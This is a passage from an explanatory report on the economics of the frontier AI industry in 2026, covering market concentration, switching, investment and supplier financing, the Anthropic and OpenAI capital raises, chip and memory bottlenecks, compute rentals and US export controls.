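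When developers serve different customers, they can create small monopolies as well as variety. On OpenRouter, the HHI was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, all well above the figure for the platform as a whole. Competition law might not treat these categories as separate markets, but a translation company may still have fewer real alternatives than the total number of developers suggests.

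### How much does price matter, and how easily do customers switch?

Studies of OpenRouter seem to conflict on whether customers care about price. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, and concluded that developers of closed models keep their pricing power for important work. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price.

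Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that offered the same open-weight model on the same day. A company that cut its price by 10 percent processed about 11 percent more tokens. Some of that increase came from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper providers. Neither study shows how many customers OpenAI would lose if it raised its prices by 10 percent.

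A developer on OpenRouter can often change models by editing a line of code. Yet MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports a surprising result, that older models often kept their users. It suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, or that customers have built their software around the old one. Either would protect established model developers. Customers may also prefer the older model, which would be no cause for concern.

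Using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90 percent of their use to a single model, which suggests they were trying out the others. Nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so many firms that used two models may have used models from only one developer.

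Fradkin found much more mixing of models, but measured it within apps rather than firms. An app may have thousands of users, so its total usage can look varied even if each user sticks to one model.

All of this evidence comes from businesses and programmers, and it ends in 2025. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies, and nearly half of the recent use was for programming. Somebody who has talked to ChatGPT every day for three years may be much less willing to switch to another provider.

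### Forces that could tip the market

Social networks tend to tip toward one winner because each new member makes the network more useful to the others. AI models lack most of this effect. As Korinek and Vipra point out, a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins.

Developers also gain indirectly from having users, because they can train their next model on what users say and do. Korinek and Vipra consider this feedback real but don't think user data are the main source of better models. Extra data also become less valuable as they accumulate, since the ten-thousandth example of a mistake improves a model less than the tenth. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if this value falls quickly enough, learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind.

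Customers could find it harder to leave an assistant that has learned their habits and projects. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, worry about this because users can't take that context with them to another developer. They suggest that the largest services might have to let users export it in a form that software can read. In 2024 they warned that the AI market might become highly concentrated, but in 2026 they found stronger competition between models than they had expected.

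Payments for training data add another fixed cost. Küsters and Kullas cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, at about $3,000 per work, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Most small developers can't afford the sums that large ones pay. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, lower this cost. DeepSeek, for example, used about 600,000 mostly synthetic reasoning examples to refine its R1 model.

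### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer with better AI may also be able to build the next model faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If, for example, the leader's internal model lets it work 50 percent faster than its closest rival, it makes as much progress in a year as the rival would in 18 months. A three-month lead then grows to nine months, measured at the rival's pace. If the larger lead gives the leader still better research tools, the gap widens faster the following year. At the extreme, a model could improve itself without human help and leave its owner with a monopoly that no rival could challenge.

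The loop depends on two conditions. As Korinek and Vipra acknowledge, further progress must not become harder so quickly that the added difficulty cancels out the benefit of better tools. The leader must also have tools that its rivals lack. If it sells its best model to everyone instead of keeping it to itself for, say, a year, rivals can use that model in their own research.

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But research also depends on finding new ideas and deciding which are worth testing, and the amount of code is a poor measure of that work.

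If AI mainly speeds up engineering and doesn't replace researchers, the leader's advantage is probably smaller, because rivals can buy much of the same engineering help. Imitation also narrows the gap, since a method is easier to find once another laboratory has shown that it works. But developers publish less than they did before ChatGPT, which slows imitation.

So far, the feedback loop hasn't given any developer a lasting lead. But it is more likely than any other force toward concentration to make past market data a poor guide to the future, because its effect could grow abruptly once AI can do more of the inventing itself.

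### Four futures for the AI market

The evidence doesn't point to one outcome, so *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four. They depend on whether models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, writes with European policy in mind and favours spreading the gains beyond the technology giants.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains |
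|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and companies with access to customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Companies with proprietary data and deep knowledge of an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and large technology companies |

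Generic AI resembles medicines whose patents have expired, which many companies can make and sell cheaply. In Brent Crude AI, different companies' tokens are interchangeable, like oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. Specialized Frontiers has many separate contests, each in a field where private data give one company a lasting advantage. In Big AI, the race for scale continues.

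Suppliers of chips and compute gain in all four scenarios. Frontier developers are much less secure. Gahntz finds that only the Big AI scenario would justify their very high valuations, so the companies that look most powerful today could be poor investments even if AI succeeds.

Brent Crude AI may be the least stable of the four. If models are interchangeable and anyone can expand supply, the Bertrand logic applies, and prices fall too low to pay for training. Several producers could survive only if something limited their output, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Oil producers have the same problem, and some limit output by agreement, which competition law generally forbids ordinary companies from doing.

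In 2025 and 2026, the frontier of the AI market most resembles the Big AI scenario, with high costs and customers who pay extra for particular models. The rest of the market is closer to the Generic AI scenario, with dozens of developers and steeply falling prices. Customers can switch from a frontier model to a cheaper one whenever the cheaper one becomes good enough for the job.

### What costs leave open

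Costs probably limit the world to a small number of frontier developers, and decisions that change those costs may have less effect than their supporters hope. In the free-entry example with a market of 1,600 and a fixed cost of 100, halving the fixed cost raises the number of developers only from three to four. A government that paid half of every developer's training costs would buy little extra competition, and even less if developers used the subsidy to train larger models.

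But it matters a lot to customers whether the market has one developer or three, and costs don't determine which it has. If two of the three developers merged, each of the remaining two would earn about 178, and a newcomer could enter and just cover its costs. Whether one did would depend on its ability to raise the money, buy the chips and reach customers, all of which other companies and governments can influence.

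Decisions have more effect on how the developers compete. A smaller rival can win customers more easily when they can take their data elsewhere, and a developer that promptly sells its best model gives up part of its research advantage. Even the fixed cost is partly a choice, because each new round of training needs a board to approve the budget and investors to fund it.

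## Who decides where the money goes?

The market researcher TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the five American hyperscalers and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). Frontier developers rent many of the same data centres, so adding their budgets to these totals would count some of the money twice.

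Different people control each source of capital, and they have different reasons to stop.

| Source of capital | Who approves it | What could make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | Executives, then the board | Shareholders who think the returns are too low |
| Bonds and private credit | The borrower's board, and the investors or funds that lend | Doubts about repayment |
| Suppliers' stakes in developers | The boards of both companies | A fall in the developer's value, or better-paying customers |
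| Sovereign wealth funds | Investment committees, usually under a board that the government appoints | New national priorities, or less money coming in |
| Venture funds and asset managers | The partners or managers who run the fund | No prospect of selling the shares at a profit |
| Stock-market listings | The developer's board, the securities regulator, and the investors who buy | A price that one side won't accept |

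### Cash flow and debt

Until recently, investors were reassured because Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the AI boom out of their own profits, according to a Fortune article (2026) on the historian Liaquat Ahamed's work. A chief executive whose company has enough cash needs only the board's agreement to build another data centre.

That cash is running short. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027. This means their businesses will bring in less cash than they spend on long-lived assets. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

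The companies are covering the gap with debt, new shares and leases, which gives outsiders more say. Large companies can sell bonds to many investors or use private credit, in which a fund lends directly and negotiates its own terms.

Some of the borrowing takes place in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own a particular asset. The vehicle borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler. Lenders may want a residual value guarantee in case the hyperscaler leaves when the lease ends. If the hyperscaler has guaranteed a value of $20 billion and the building sells for $12 billion, the hyperscaler owes the other $8 billion. It therefore keeps part of the risk even though another company took out the loan. S&P warns that these arrangements make it harder to judge how much a company really owes.

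This kind of finance favours companies that are already large. A lender can rely on Microsoft to pay the rent from its software business if demand for AI disappoints, but a young developer has no other business to fall back on.

### How supplier financing works

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it buying chips from the investor. If the chips cost $4 billion to produce, the chip maker gets its $10 billion back and has spent only $4 billion in cash for a $10 billion stake. It gains on the deal if the stake keeps more than 40 percent of its value. It can also report $10 billion in sales.

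But if chips are scarce, the maker could have sold them to somebody else for $10 billion in cash. It would then have been $6 billion better off instead of $4 billion worse off. The difference is $10 billion, so the chip maker paid full price for its stake.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If *q* is the share of the chips that other customers would have bought, the real cost of the stake is

$4 billion + *q* × $6 billion

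When other customers would have taken half of the chips, the stake costs $7 billion.

A supplier may accept the full cost because it expects the stake to rise in value or wants to keep the developer from adopting a rival's chips. Nvidia has another reason to support independent developers, since Google and Amazon design their own chips.

The discount is largest when other demand is weakest, which is also when reported sales are most misleading. An outsider who sees $10 billion of revenue may conclude that customers are eager for chips, although the supplier provided the money.

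### The largest deals

Siegler (2026) estimated in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that Microsoft would own 23 percent of OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank 13 percent, Amazon 6 percent and Nvidia 4 percent, once they had made all the investments they promised in early 2026. Together they would own almost half the company. The figures are rough because the developers have raised money many times on complicated terms.

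Amazon and Google are the largest outside investors in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens and Google's at roughly 14 percent, before Anthropic's stock-market listing diluted both. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives the terms of Amazon's investment, based on Amazon's quarterly report. The figure for Google's spending agreement is less certain than the others and comes from Parameter, an investment site.

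| Investor and developer | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion at once and up to $35 billion later | The later payments depend on conditions, which may include a stock-market listing |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion | Replaced an earlier plan for up to $100 billion |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | $64.6 billion in total | Includes $30 billion in three equal instalments |
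| Google in Anthropic | Up to $40 billion | Anthropic is to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion from 2023 to 2025, with an option to invest up to $5 billion more | Non-voting shares, and a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute |
| Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic | $10 billion and $5 billion | Investments that preceded Anthropic's February 2026 funding round |

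Google's deal is much less circular than the chip maker's in the example. Even the full $40 billion investment would cover only a fifth of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on Google's cloud. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

Suppliers' stakes can also raise their reported profits before they sell any shares. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, and $12.3 billion of this came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. Amazon would have to report losses if the valuation fell.

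### What investors get besides shares

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition authority, ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft has publicly reported investing $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the investors received in return.

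The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the cloud services of the company that invested in them. The staff call this "circular spending" and say it may reduce what a cloud company stands to lose. The cloud companies also received shares, rights to a portion of revenue, and varying degrees of influence. Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to be consulted, or potential influence through board seats. They also left open the possibility that the cloud company would later buy the developer.

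Developers got discounted compute and access to the cloud companies' customers. They also shared technology, financial results and information about their models' performance with these companies, all three of which were building competing models. The partners could place engineers in each other's companies and design chips together. A developer that has adapted its models to one company's chips may find it expensive to leave, even after its spending commitment ends.

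These findings come from confidential documents, which makes them better evidence than press reports. But the documents only go up to September 2024, and not every term applied to every partnership. The staff identified risks to watch but did not try to determine whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026 (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, but the total is capped, so once OpenAI reaches the cap it will keep all the revenue from further sales.

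The partnerships are also no longer exclusive. OpenAI now runs many of its models on chips owned by Oracle and CoreWeave, and Amazon has become a shareholder. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. These deals make each developer less dependent on any one cloud company, but they also give Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia stakes in both leading independent developers.

An investor that owns shares in two rivals has less to gain from a price war between them, because one company may win its new customers from the other. So far there is little sign that shared investors have softened competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. These investors hold minority stakes, some without voting rights.

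Cloud companies also earn money from developers apart from any return on their shares. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16 percent on those sales, according to Peterson. A cloud company can therefore collect rent on its data centres and fees on a developer's sales even if its stake in that developer turns out to be a poor investment.

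### Sovereign and venture investors

GIC and Temasek, two investment companies owned by the government of Singapore, invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. Asset managers such as Blackstone, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price also invested, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. OpenAI held talks with funds from the United Arab Emirates later in the year.

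A sovereign fund can wait longer for a profit than a venture fund, which normally has to return its investors' money after about a decade. Its government may also want something other than profit, such as a local data centre or better access to the technology. In a private funding round, one or a few lead investors usually negotiate the price, and the others can only accept it or decline to invest.

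Venture funding is highly concentrated if the term covers every investment in a private AI company. OpenAI announced $122 billion of commitments in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, for a total of $217 billion in less than half a year. In 2024, the consultancy EY forecast that generative AI companies worldwide would raise about $12 billion of venture capital that year, a figure cited by the FTC's staff. That is about a tenth of OpenAI's March round.

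Traditional venture funds supplied little of OpenAI's $122 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, or 90 percent, by Siegler's account. About two dozen other investors put in the remaining $12 billion. A venture fund can still back a young developer or an application company, but few can invest as much as a frontier developer needs. Founders who want to compete at the frontier must eventually raise money from a technology giant, a government or the stock market.

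### The stock-market listings

Anthropic shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. According to Combs (2026), the listing was the largest in history, overtaking SpaceX's, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic also privately sold $26 billion of shares, at the same price, to seven suppliers of chips, memory or cloud computing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of TSMC. They provided more than a fifth of the new money. Anthropic's board had to approve the sale, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission had to declare the public offering's registration effective. The commission checks whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, but it doesn't judge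 whether the shares are worth the price.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The offering covered only about 6 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price for all of it. Public shareholders can now sell whenever they lose confidence, but Anthropic's special voting arrangements limit their power over management.

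Anthropic will need the money from its listing. Before the listing, it had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow, according to PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment. The listing raised almost as much. But Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and Peterson cites a report that it must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If the obligations were spread evenly, the money from the listing would cover a little over two years of them.

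OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to "get our feet under us" before listing, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). In September the company sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than expected. It had received about $11 billion by early November, and on 2 December it was still struggling to raise the rest, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If a listing is one of Amazon's conditions, the delay may hold up part of Amazon's $35 billion.

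### The profits that investors expect

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, up 77 percent from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its sales to businesses more than doubled. But Peterson cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates from 2026 to 2030, or about $56 billion a year on average. The $11 billion it raised in November would cover about ten weeks of that shortfall.

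When OpenAI began looking for $30 billion, press reports put its annual revenue at nearly $70 billion. Axios later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full. The corrected figure of $50 billion does not. The correction may have discouraged investors, but while the valuation fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, it rose from about 20 times revenue to 25 times.

Investors who pay such prices are betting on profits far in the future. Peterson worked out how much revenue would justify the valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The calculation adds up each year's expected cash, with a deduction for the wait:

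Value = R₁m₁/(1 + r) + … + R₁₀m₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

Here R is a year's revenue, m is the share of it left as free cash, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the growth rate after year ten. The last term is the value of all free cash after year ten.

In the main case, investors require 15 percent a year, the cash margin rises from −10 to 25 percent, and growth after year ten is 2 percent. OpenAI then needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which produces $330 billion of free cash. The free cash from all later years would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten (330 × 1.02/0.13). That is worth about $640 billion today (dividing by 1.15¹⁰), or three-quarters of OpenAI's valuation.

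| Assumptions | Revenue OpenAI needs in year ten | Revenue Anthropic needs in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% cash margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 10% return, 25% cash margin | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% return, 40% cash margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |

The revenue that OpenAI needs depends heavily on the return investors require. It falls by more than half if they accept 10 percent a year instead of 15. A change in investors' mood or a rise in interest rates can therefore cut off funding even if nothing has changed at the developer. Early losses matter less. Including the projected $278 billion deficit raises OpenAI's requirement in the main case to $1.63 trillion.

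Every version of Peterson's analysis assumes that the developers still earn large margins after ten years. The results vary too widely for a forecast, and Peterson doesn't claim to know what investors expect. But if rivals sell interchangeable models at close to running costs, those margins disappear. Investors who buy at these prices are therefore betting that competition will stay limited or that the developers will find other ways to profit.

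This gives developers a reason to expand beyond selling access to models. Peterson finds that OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, has set up a company that helps businesses install AI, and has proposed taking a share of the proceeds from scientific discoveries. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up. Ordinary consulting would not bring in enough money. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3 percent of what OpenAI would need annually in the main case. The pressure to justify their valuations may push developers to compete with the companies that buy their models.

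Anthropic went from an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 to operating income of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). That improvement helps explain why it could raise over $100 billion in the same month that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. When investors can choose between frontier developers, a few quarters of better results can determine which one gets the money to build more.

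### Would a bust make the largest firms larger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like the one in the American railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026).

In 1873, the failure of Jay Cooke's bank set off a crash that bankrupted more than a hundred railroads. The AI boom is larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom was. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites a Brookings projection that AI investment will average 3.22 percent of GDP through 2032, compared with 2.24 percent for the railroads.

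History supports Wheeler on consolidation. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage by the early 1900s. Electricity companies and telecommunications carriers also consolidated after their busts. But the public kept much of the benefit, because the tracks, power stations and cables lasted for decades and their owners couldn't capture all the gains. For example, a railroad charged a farmer by weight and distance and had no claim on a better harvest.

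Kshirsagar doubts that AI would follow this pattern, because the chips may be useful for only one to three years. A newcomer who bought a bankrupt company's old chips would still be at a disadvantage against hyperscalers with new ones. Cloud companies can also see which applications are succeeding and build their own versions. The argument about the chips' short useful life is weaker for the rest of a data centre, because the building and its electricity connection last much longer and a buyer could install new chips.

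Kshirsagar expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to survive because they had massive, continuous free cash flow. S&P now forecasts that all four will spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, which undermines part of that case. But they can improve their cash flow by building less, and they would still have their advertising, software or retail businesses. OpenAI has much less room to cut back because it has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to one report.

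A bust would also hurt the hyperscalers through their customers. If OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't pay its cloud bills, the cloud companies would lose both income and much of the value of their stakes, and they would have expensive data centres to fill. They might then buy a failing developer to protect what they had already spent. An 80 percent fall would reduce Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing value to $300 billion. Far more buyers could afford it at that price, though competition authorities could object.

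The outcome would depend on the cause. If lenders and investors became cautious, companies that rely on outside money would fail first, and Wheeler's prediction would probably be right. If models became interchangeable and their prices collapsed, frontier developers would suffer, but application companies would pay less for models. If customers wanted much less AI than expected, the companies with the most data centres would lose the most and might have little interest in acquisitions.

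Open-weight models offer some protection in every case, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer goes bankrupt. Kshirsagar suggests that they could be the useful assets an AI bust leaves behind, as fibre-optic cables were after the telecommunications bust. But someone would still have to pay to train the next generation, and a bust would make that money harder to find.

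## Who decides who gets the chips?

A developer that has raised $100 billion may still not be able to buy all the chips it wants. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chip companies choose which customers to serve first, but only from among those that governments allow to buy.

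### From the lithography machine to the grid

Nearly every AI chip passes through TSMC, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed it. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and cuts the wafers into logic dies, which do the calculating. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that supply the logic dies with data. TSMC then joins the two in one package, usually by a method called CoWoS. The package goes into a server in a data centre with enough electricity to run it.

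| Step | Who controls it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, which needs export licences from the Dutch government | How many machines ASML can build |
| Logic dies | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Factory space, which AI chips share with phone chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Factory space, nearly all of it already serving AI |
| Packaging | TSMC | Packaging lines, nearly all of them already serving AI |
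| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | The capacity that designers can reserve at the steps above |
| Data centre | Hyperscalers, smaller clouds and a few developers | Land, cooling, equipment and money |
| Grid connection | Electricity companies and grid operators, under public regulators | Spare power stations and lines |

The scarcest input sets the limit for all the others. Suppose there are enough logic dies this year for L chips and enough packaging for P. There are also M stacks of memory and E kilowatts of new power, and each chip needs *m* stacks and *e* kilowatts. The number of new chips that can run is then

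min(L, P, M/m, E/e)

If there is enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million, power for 9 million and memory for 7 million, only 7 million chips can be built and run. A new power station would not raise that number, but 10 percent more memory would raise it by 700,000. Course material from Stanford explains that the companies at the scarcest step can charge the most, and that profits shift when the shortage moves to another step.

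Memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. In December, a Micron executive said the gap between demand and supply was the largest in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. TSMC can move some logic capacity from phones to AI if AI companies outbid phone makers. Other buyers use little HBM or CoWoS packaging, so getting much more of either for AI requires new factories.

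Shortages of memory and packaging were still affecting how companies bought cloud capacity in June 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). Chip analyst Dylan Patel expected logic wafers and memory to be the main limits from 2026, and EUV machines from about 2028. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year. A gigawatt of AI chips requires about 3.5 machines, so the roughly 700 that should exist by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips, even if they made nothing else. These figures are a second-hand account of one analyst's forecast, but they explain why money alone can't remove the limit quickly.

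Electricity can also be the limit. Patel thought that electricity and data centres were the limits in 2024 and 2025. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling and other equipment add to this. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has more than 300 megawatts for just over 220,000 chips, or nearly 1,400 watts each. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site can run about 730,000 chips.

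A company cannot use its chips without power. The local electricity company and the grid operator decide when a site of this size can connect, after checking whether their lines and power stations can carry the load. In the United States, state and federal regulators also decide who pays for the upgrades. A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating its own power, as Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but it then needs turbines and a permit from the environmental regulator.

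### Who is served first

A chip company with 100,000 chips and orders for 150,000 could raise its price until a third of the orders disappeared. It may instead keep its price the same and choose among the buyers. It can then favour customers who will buy the next generation, whose data centres are ready, or who aren't designing a competing chip. It can also keep several customers in business instead of depending on the richest one. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from the list price about who will get the chips.

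Chip designers face the same problem one step upstream. By Patel's account, Nvidia secured more than 70 percent of TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometre chips by 2027 because it committed to buying earlier than Google and Amazon did. Committing early is risky because the designer may owe money for capacity it turns out not to need, but Nvidia could afford that risk. A rival with an equally good design may now have to wait for manufacturing capacity, and any developer that hoped to use the rival's chips may have to wait for them too.

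Long contracts work similarly between developers and clouds. A cloud company can borrow more easily to build a data centre if a customer has promised to rent it for years, so it tends to serve that customer first. This favours developers with investors behind them and leaves less capacity for anyone who wants to rent for a month. Priorities get more complicated when a supplier also invests in its customers or competes with them. Google must divide its TPUs between its own models, its cloud customers and Anthropic, in which it owns a stake. The US Department of Justice has opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

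When a supplier has already allocated its chips, a developer can still rent from somebody who has too many.

### SpaceX rents out its chips

Anthropic planned for its business to grow tenfold in 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet that demand, and its customers ran into usage limits.

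SpaceX had the opposite problem. It had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because the connection was delayed and the chips were mismatched, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That made the site less useful for training SpaceX's model, Grok, but another company could still use it. Although Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, SpaceX agreed to hand over all of Colossus 1 within the month, far faster than anyone could have built a comparable site.

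The agreement soon grew to cover about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to Fortune. Google followed within weeks, taking about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month. It owns more AI compute than anyone else but was still short enough to rent from a competitor. Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each chip and Google about $8,360, so there was no single market price for a rented chip. The gap doesn't prove that SpaceX gave Anthropic a better deal, because Google may have rented newer chips.

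Either side could originally end Anthropic's agreement to buy computing from SpaceX on 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Anthropic's later filing shows different terms, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). There are now two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice on the first until January 2027, or on the second until March. Google can leave its agreement on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk says it wants more capacity, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

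These rentals moved chips from a developer with fewer customers to one with more customers than it could serve. Renting helps a successful developer grow without owning a data centre, but SpaceX can take the chips back in a few months if Grok needs them. Smaller developers can also rent if they can raise the money. Reflection AI, a young American developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Nvidia gains from both sides of that deal because it sells chips to SpaceX and has invested in Reflection.

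### How an export control works

Governments can overrule all of these arrangements. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips need an export licence. The foreign direct product rule extends its authority to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including chips from factories in Taiwan. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering a chip from TSMC instead of Nvidia.

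An exporter first checks the chip against a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, a designer can't get a chip under the threshold just by quoting its speed for longer numbers, which it processes more slowly.

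If the chip is above the threshold, the exporter checks where it is going, which company will use it and where that company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The exporter then applies for any licence it needs. BIS reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State. Officials almost always refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", but have much more discretion under "case-by-case" review. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as a limit on quantity.

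The last safeguard, checking the end user, is the hardest to carry out because chips pass through server makers, distributors and clouds before anyone uses them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Megaspeed later resisted letting Nvidia look at some of the chips in its data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang conceded at the hearing that Nvidia's most advanced chips were being smuggled into China, which he had long denied.

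### From October 2022 to the diffusion framework

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The original threshold covered both the speed of each chip and the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had a slower connection and was legal to sell to China.

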